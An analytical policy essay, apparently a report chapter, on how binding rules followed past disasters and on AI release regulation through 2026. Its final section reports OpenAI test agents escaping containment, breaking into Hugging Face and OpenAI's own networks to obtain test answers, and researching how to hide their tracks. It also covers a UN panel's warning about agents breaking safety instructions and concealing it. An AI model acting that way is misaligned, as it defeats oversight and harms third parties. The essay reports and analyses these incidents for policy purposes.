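As with Tylenol, the rules came before anybody had identified the attacker. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who studied anthrax at an Army laboratory, was responsible for the letters. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and another National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a government employee with authorized access, and a register of laboratories would have done little to stop him. Lawmakers had responded to the general danger the letters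 revealed, and their rule may not have suited this attack well.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

In May 2021 criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline's computers, locked its files and demanded a ransom. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution. The shutdown disrupted fuel supplies across the southeastern United States for days, as ITPro's *US has new cyber security rules for pipelines* reported.

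The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), better known for searching airline passengers, is responsible for pipeline security. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, explains that Congress gave TSA the power to regulate pipeline security in 2007. TSA chose to use voluntary guidelines with the industry, and kept doing so despite several calls for mandatory standards.

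TSA stopped relying on voluntary guidelines alone within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack. Its *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators* (2021) announced an emergency directive on May 27. Companies with critical pipelines had to report cyberattacks to the government, name a security coordinator available at any hour, and compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines. These requirements were cheap to meet and hard to object to. In July TSA issued a more ambitious directive that required specific technical protections. According to the National Security Archive's *Cyber Brief After Colonial Pipeline DHS Less Advice More Rules* (2021), the attack had exposed the lack of cybersecurity regulations for pipelines as well as the weakness of the networks.

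TSA could move so fast because an emergency directive skips the usual public comment period, but that also gave companies little chance to point out mistakes. They complained that the July directive was too prescriptive, and in 2022 TSA rewrote it to specify results more than methods.

Emergency directives also expire unless TSA renews them. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) records that a government oversight board ratified the latest versions in June and August 2024. CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners* describes this as securing the requirements for another year before the change of president. They were still in force in January 2026, when a company with a critical pipeline had to get TSA's approval for its cybersecurity plan and then follow it, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*. The directives have therefore lasted through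 a series of renewals rather than as an ordinary regulation.

All these duties fall on the potential victims. The criminals who wrote the ransomware were out of reach, and nobody proposed a standard for the tools they used. A government could respond to an AI-assisted attack in the same way.

### Bhopal and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of poisonous gas, methyl isocyanate, that killed thousands of people. The American response was only partly voluntary, though people often call it voluntary.

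Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, and according to the Congressional Research Service (2009), Bhopal motivated many of its supporters. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *What is EPCRA?* that the act required emergency planning and public reports on the hazardous chemicals companies stored and released. The act did not set safety rules for running a plant. According to EPA's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions Overview*, a 1990 law ordered the agency to write an accident prevention rule, which it based on existing industry codes. South Carolina DHEC's *Preventing Accidental Releases* dates the rule to 1996, more than eleven years after Bhopal.

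In the meantime, the Chemical Manufacturers Association set up the industry's own program, Responsible Care. It adopted the program in October 1989, after a decade in which the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent. The program had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Every member of the association had to adopt it, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

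These details come from *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), which tested whether the program reduced pollution. The test was possible because the 1986 disclosure law required plants to report their toxic emissions every year. The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members of the program, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

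A simple comparison of total emissions would have been misleading because some chemicals are much more poisonous than others and large plants emit more. King and Lenox therefore took three steps:

1. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. The weight was one divided by the number of pounds that a company could spill before it had to notify the authorities. A pound of arsenic, with a limit of one pound, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
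2. For every branch of the industry and every year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this got a poor score. They then averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving more weight to the larger ones.
3. They compared how fast members and non-members improved from one year to the next, using the regression *improvement* = β′*x* + δ*R* + ε. Here *R* is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member, *x* contains other characteristics such as size and earlier pollution, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. If the program worked, δ should be positive.

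In the main regressions δ was negative, so members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. Members also tended to start out dirtier than other companies in the same branch. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

King and Lenox were cautious about the negative result, which was no longer statistically significant when they also controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test was weak, however, because few companies joined or left Responsible Care. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The study is better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed that improvement.

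Later research found worse results for pollution and better results for safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data up to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that the program raised pollution from members' plants by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants. A companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that the program prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

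A plausible explanation is that companies had their own reasons to use advice about accidents, because an explosion destroys their own equipment. Most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people, so companies had less reason to spend money on emissions when nobody would check. King and Lenox also argue that Responsible Care was a response to the industry's bad name, and that a trade association can improve its members' reputation by working on public opinion instead of on the problem.

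King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with INPO, which had a federal regulator behind it, and suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders. The chemical industry moved in this direction when it made independent certification compulsory for all Responsible Care participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the program.

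### East Palestine, 2023

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing* reports that 38 cars left the track, 11 of them carrying hazardous material. Days later, officials had the chemicals in five tank cars released and burned, sending a dark cloud over the town. Nobody died, but television showed pictures of it for weeks.

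Railroads already had trackside detectors that measure the temperature of bearings on passing trains. Federal rules did not require them, and each company decided how far apart to put them and at what temperature to stop a train. After the derailment, the large railroads promised to install more detectors and use a common temperature limit.

A bill to tighten rail safety requirements had sponsors from both parties, including J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio. It passed a Senate committee in 2023, but Safety+Health's *Bipartisan Railway Safety Act reintroduced in the Senate* says it stalled after opposition from railroad executives and Republicans. News 5 Cleveland reports that the industry objected to many parts of the bill, especially a requirement that every train have at least two crew members. That requirement had little to do with bearings, but labor unions had wanted one like it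 for years.

The Senate never voted on the bill. Senators introduced a new version in 2026, three years after the derailment, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act*. In May a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the measure to a large transportation bill. The Office of Congressman Deluzio's *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His 'Railway Safety Act' Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill* called this the most momentum for rail safety in years.

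The grid reliability law had stalled until it was attached to a bill that Congress had to pass in 2005. The same approach had not worked for the rail measure by the autumn of 2026. In July, the transportation secretary asked Congress to include the measure in either the full bill or a temporary extension. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026), in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, reported that the chair of a key Senate committee was leaning against putting it in an extension. In early October, News and Sentinel's *Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored* (2026) still complained of inaction and welcomed a much smaller bill to raise federal rail inspectors' pay as "a starting point, at least."

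Regulators did somewhat more than Congress. In 2024 the Department of Transportation finished a rule on crew size and another requiring railroads to give emergency workers immediate information about hazardous cargo. The department had been preparing both rules before the derailment, and neither required railroads to use bearing detectors.

### Which features go with a binding rule

The table compares the six cases on four features that might make a binding rule more likely. Several entries are judgments, and reasonable people could disagree with some of them.

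| Case | Binding rule, and delay after the disaster | Cheap, obvious fix? | Agency already had power? | Few firms to bind? | Strong opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol, 1982 | Packaging rule after 1 month | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Law after 152 months, no final rule by September 2025 | No | No, until 2007 | No | Unclear |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Registration law after 9 months, rules in force after 17 | Partly | Only over transfers | Yes, a few hundred laboratories | No |
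| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Directive after less than 1 month | Yes, for the first directive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Disclosure law after 22 months, prevention rule after about 138 | No | Not for accident prevention | No | Probably |
| East Palestine, 2023 | No new law after 44 months | For detectors, but not for the whole bill | Yes, over most rail safety | Yes, for the large railroads | Yes |

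In the two fastest responses, the fix was cheap, an agency could act without Congress, and there was no strong opponent. Deepwater Horizon only partly fits this pattern because the industry's main lobby objected.

Existing legal power seems to help agencies regulate much faster, but it is clearly not enough. An agency apparently also needs a recent reason to use it. TSA left its power over pipelines unused for 14 years, until an attack made voluntary guidelines look inadequate. DHS has been legally required to regulate ammonium nitrate since 2007 and has not finished a rule. Federal rail regulators could have required bearing detectors before or after the East Palestine derailment.

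The number of firms in an industry is a weak guide to whether a binding rule will follow a disaster. The FDA imposed a binding rule on a whole industry of drug makers in weeks, while a handful of large railroads and their allies helped hold up a bill for more than three years. A small group of firms is easier to inspect, as INPO found, but it may also organize more easily against a law.

Opposition also depends on what else is in the proposal. The railroads had promised to improve their detectors, so a short rule on detectors might have met less resistance than a bill that also covered crew size and penalties, but this is speculation because nobody tried it. Disputes over unrelated provisions had similarly delayed the grid law.

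In these cases, the number of deaths barely predicts whether or how quickly a binding rule followed. The Colonial Pipeline attack killed nobody and led to a directive in 20 days, and the packaging rule followed seven deaths. Much higher death tolls, 168 in the Oklahoma City bombing and thousands at Bhopal, did not bring faster rules. The prevention rule that followed Bhopal took more than a decade. Distance may explain part of that delay, since the victims were not American voters.

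Six cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations do not appear in the table, and the features that seem to matter tend to appear together. Cheap fixes, for example, are the ones that few people oppose, so nobody can separate the effect of low cost from the effect of weak opposition. The cases were also not chosen at random. Misuse that harmed people and then dropped out of the news is much harder to find than the Tylenol murders, so the table probably makes binding rules look more common than they are.

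The cases are more useful as counterexamples, because a single one can disprove a claim that something always or never happens. The Tylenol case shows that regulators can impose binding rules on a product's maker before they know who misused the product.

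## 2023 to mid-2026: who could stop the release of an AI model

The Food and Drug Administration could act within weeks of the Tylenol murders because it already regulated how companies packaged drugs. When 2026 began, no American agency had comparable authority over AI models. Developers had made pledges, California's first law on the subject was just coming into force, and the European Union had imposed some binding duties. But in June 2026 the federal government forced two models off the market, using an export law it had never applied in this way.

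### Pledges, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that insiders and outside experts would test their models before release. Their only agreement about model weights was that a company should release them intentionally and after considering the security risks. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 three days earlier and could easily accept this term.

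Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum funds research, describes good testing practice and helps members share information about threats. It has no inspectors like INPO's and cannot stop a member from releasing a model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.AI), promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. Taken literally, the promise was a release standard, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that each of the three leading developers has since walked back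 or worked around its safety commitments.

The Biden administration imposed one binding duty through an executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government but gave officials no power to block a release. The order also commissioned a study of open-weight models, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended monitoring the models' risks but not restricting them for the time being. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

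### What the state laws require

In 2024, California's legislature passed a release standard, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the country's first legislation on frontier AI safety.

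SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a short report on such a model's intended uses and any restrictions by the time it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk and publish a framework for managing it. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover outside assessments, responses to safety incidents and the protection of unreleased weights.

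New York briefly went further with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul had signed it on the condition that legislators would amend it, and the version she approved on March 27, 2026 no longer contained the prohibition. Legislators also dropped a requirement for annual independent audits and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

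Illinois brought the audits back in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main step beyond the California and New York laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

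None of the three laws lets a state official examine a model and block its release. New York and Illinois will come closest from January 2027, when a large developer may not deploy a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. New York's statement covers things like the company's owners and contacts, and contains no information about the model's safety.

The frameworks may matter more. A large developer has to comply with the framework it publishes, which makes some voluntary pledges enforceable. If the framework says the company will not release a model above a certain level of risk, releasing one anyway breaks the law. However, the company can rewrite its framework, and in Illinois it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. The fines are also small, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's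 annual revenue.

Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, at least in Illinois, because the definition includes making a model available for copying and modification. But the compute threshold probably excludes many open models. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer models may be much closer to it, but a threshold based on computing power will miss a dangerous model if its developer trained it efficiently enough to stay below it.

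### What the European Union requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required all developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It also requires them to prepare technical documentation, except for free and open-source models that do not pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

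Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Developers of open-weight models are not exempt from these duties. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

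ARI is therefore right that no American statute requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The European rule does require developers to reduce systemic risks, but it does not define how much reduction is enough. A code of practice, which most of the leading Western developers signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign, fills in some of the detail. Signatories promise to write a safety report before they put a model on the market and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the report, but developers do not need its approval to release a model.

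The Commission can act after release. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are a serious threat to a company that runs its model as a service, but they come too late once a model's weights are public. A fine would also be difficult to collect from a foreign developer with no business in Europe.

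China requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers many generative AI services to the public in China. This is a binding release standard of a kind, but it largely concerns political and other illegal content. It mostly does not cover Chinese companies that publish model weights for foreigners to download.

### Washington's voluntary framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary procedure:

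1. Agencies develop a classified test of how good a model is at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The order is about hacking, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but this does not stop an agency from requiring a license under some other law.

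The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. The agreements also cover biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the new framework in August but had not published it by September 10. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

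On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more binding proposal for comment, a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill much like SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and mandatory frameworks, but fines of up to $1 million a day. For three years, the bill would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of models, though not those on their use or deployment. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of all three states. Safety groups immediately objected to the override. A state release standard might survive as a rule on deployment, but a developer would presumably argue that it was a rule on development.

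The companies disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compared their proposals. OpenAI's blueprint, published on June 2, would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release but would not let it block the release, and the company could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed testing modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

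### The order to Anthropic

Two days after Anthropic published that proposal, the government used other means to stop one of Anthropic's own deployments. The company had restricted Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected organizations. In April the White House had already objected to a plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to around 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The objection apparently had no legal order behind it.

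On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse for hacking. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter forbidding it to make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available without a license to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

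The immediate cause was a warning, not an attack. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Freifeld (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, that approval did not protect Anthropic from the government's action three days later.

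Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a license for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The department often restricts sales of chip equipment through private letters like Lutnick's, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of his letter unprecedented.

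Mayer Brown points out several legal weaknesses in the order. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill to give it authority over remote access was still pending in Congress. It had also used a rule about particular countries to require a license worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

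The department lifted the controls on June 30, so the models came back without a court ruling. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. These terms bind Anthropic more tightly than any state law does, but they apply to only one company and were not adopted as a rule.

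This power would work badly against open weights. American export regulations generally do not cover published technology and software. The order was effective because Anthropic ran Fable 5 on computers it controlled and could switch the model off in a day. Officials might try to forbid an American company from publishing weights, but they have no similar power over a model that a Chinese company developed and published.

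### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 companies on June 26. After CAISI did more testing, OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9.

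The government cited no legal power because it had made only a request. When journalists wrote that it had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official denied it and said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that "no such permission is required or granted". This is formally correct, and OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate and had been discussing the model with officials since before the order to Anthropic. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's best models, so OpenAI almost certainly saw some risk in refusing.

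TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* says the administration approved customers for the preview case by case and that its criteria were unclear. In July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that officials were now deciding who could use future models early. The White House again denied that it approved releases.

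ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme, and companies did wait for officials before releasing models. But under a licensing scheme, applicants normally know what they have to show and can use those criteria to contest a rejection. The government published no criteria, so outsiders could not tell whether it was treating companies alike. Some suspected that it had singled out Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

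### Where no binding release standard exists

By mid-2026, neither the US federal government nor any state required a model to meet a safety standard before release. The EU had binding safety duties but did not require developers to get approval before release. The gap was widest for open-weight models, because a developer outside the EU and the United States could publish a model of any capability, and either government could at most penalize the company afterwards.

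| Instrument | Binding? | Before or after release? | Covers open weights? | Reaches a foreign developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges of 2023 and 2024 | No | Before | Yes | Only if it signed |
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Report due by release, incident reports after | Yes, above the compute threshold | Perhaps; the law sets no express territorial limit |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Filing and report due by release, incident reports after | Yes, above the compute threshold | If the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
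| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, in stages from January 2027 | Filing and report due by release, audits every year | Yes, above the compute threshold | If it deploys or operates the model in Illinois |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Both, but no approval before release | Yes, with full duties for systemic risk | Yes, if it puts the model on the EU market |
| Chinese registration rules | Yes | Before | Mostly not, unless part of a public service | If it offers a service in China |
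| June 2026 executive order | No | Before | Yes, if the developer volunteers | Only if it volunteers |
| Great American AI Act | No, a draft | Mainly published frameworks | Not expressly excluded in the published summaries | Unclear |
| Commerce Department letter | Yes, for the company that receives it | Either; three days after release for Fable 5 | Generally not after publication | Generally not |
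| White House request | No | Before | Only if the developer agrees | Only if it agrees |

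## Mid-2026 to December 2026: AI incidents and what governments did

On July 16, 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a model that chooses its own steps and uses other software to carry out a long task. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that two of its models were responsible. The months that followed are the closest available test of whether an AI disaster would lead to binding release rules, but the test is imperfect because nobody had deliberately misused the models and OpenAI had not published their weights.

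### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. Alspach explains in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026) that the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test. In the Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, compares them to a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key.

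More details of the breach came out on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated it independently, found that more than 700 agents took part and extensively researched how to cover their tracks, according to *OpenAI says AI agents hacked its own networks during tests*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. OpenAI's own 37-page report revealed that its agents had also broken into the company's networks.

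As far as is known, the harm was limited and nobody was hurt. According to Free Press Journal's *Explained*, the intruder obtained internal credentials, and Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of its actions within hours.

The public learned of the break-in from the victim. OpenAI did not notice what its agents were doing until well after the danger had passed and the FBI knew about the break-in. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before it.

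Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The incident was an accident inside a company, so it resembles Three Mile Island more than the Tylenol murders. A release standard might not have prevented it, because such a standard applies when a company releases a model, and these agents escaped during the kind of hacking test that the standard would probably require.

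Government testers also examined GPT-5.6 during part of the same period, before OpenAI launched it on July 9. Either they did not know how OpenAI's agents were behaving, or they did not consider the behavior a reason to delay the launch.

### The company or the technology?

OpenAI acknowledged that its containment and monitoring had not kept up with the abilities it was testing. Critics thought the company was still blaming its software too much. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that switching off safeguards was a human decision and that the system had followed its instructions. Shea-Blymyer was more struck by how little direction the agents had needed. He called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a hacking operation by a language model.

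In September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

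Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected corporate liability, a remedy with a long record.

The two explanations point toward different legal responses. If OpenAI was simply careless, courts and consumer protection agencies may be able to deal with it under existing law. If training tends to produce agents that break rules and conceal it, a careful company could have the same accident, and the case for making every developer pass an outside test is stronger. The panel's statement is consistent with both explanations. Similar incidents at other companies lend some support to the second, though several companies could have been careless at the same time. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'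 Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, points out in its summary that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to recognize every emerging pattern. American nuclear operators had this problem with stuck valves before 1979. The panel reviewed how nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity handle such risks, but it made no recommendations and left the choice to governments.

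### The states act first

State attorneys general were the first officials to put legal pressure on OpenAI. In early August a coalition of states demanded that the company stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in until it could show the testing was safe. On August 24 Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, who called the incident an "AI lab leak", announced that he was investigating whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws.

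Like the Food and Drug Administration in 1982, the attorneys general could act within weeks because they already had the legal power. They can use consumer protection law to punish a company for unsafe conduct, but it does not specify the tests a model must pass before release.

OpenAI announced in mid-August that it would slow down developing new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. The Jerusalem Post points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it may have been as worried about investors as about the states. OpenAI later delayed the share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

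### Attacks that did involve open-weight models

The same summer, there was evidence of real misuse of open-weight models, on a larger scale but less dramatic. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported findings by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks on foreign targets since they began giving routine work to DeepSeek and other open models. TeamT5 found that the groups also used AI to develop advanced malware.

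The models may not have caused the increase, because the groups might have stepped up their attacks anyway for political reasons. TeamT5's researchers could not always identify which model a group had used, but they said DeepSeek's models are generally popular with hackers in China because they perform well and are easy to customize. Attacks that use open-weight models are hard to trace to a particular model because investigators have no company records to consult and must rely on whatever evidence the attack leaves behind.

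The hackers were experienced and used models well behind the best American ones. A release standard that applied only to the most powerful models would probably not have covered some of the models they used. DeepSeek's V3, for example, falls far below the computing threshold in the state laws.

Attackers use closed models as well as open ones. In October, WIRED reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found four groups using Claude and DeepSeek models. Anthropic can at least ban customers it catches misusing Claude. If attackers can use both kinds of model, it becomes harder to show that an attack depended on the publication of a particular set of weights.

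State-linked hacking of this kind is a poor focusing event. It consists of many separate intrusions, the victims may not want publicity, and most of the public learns of it from a research firm's statistics. In September, senators explaining why Congress had to act talked about rogue agents and biological or nuclear threats.

### September in Congress

In early September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. A week later, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, members of both parties were starting new efforts to regulate AI and reviving old ones:

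- Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their existing bill, which would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Their letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and said that evaluations led by the industry were not enough.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a bill requiring AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate.
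- Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who had published the Great American AI Act for comment in June, were promoting a comprehensive bill called the Frontier Act.

It is hard to say how much of this burst of activity was due to the Hugging Face incident. Hawley and Blumenthal cited that incident, or at least ones like it, but the employees' warnings came much closer in time to the activity. The incident and the warnings probably reinforced each other, since the warnings would have sounded more speculative without a recent break-in.

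The talks most likely to succeed involved Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports the bill's terms, which Reuters learned from people close to the talks. The bill would impose a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge that decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. If Congress had passed a bill on these terms, the United States would have had its first binding release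 standard.

The negotiators had not published a text or agreed on how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. If developers run the tests and report the results themselves, the government may have little basis for blocking the release of an unsafe model.

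The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the parties still had no agreement. His committee therefore could not take up a bill until the "lame duck" session between the November 3 election and the start of the new Congress in January. He said this frustrated him.

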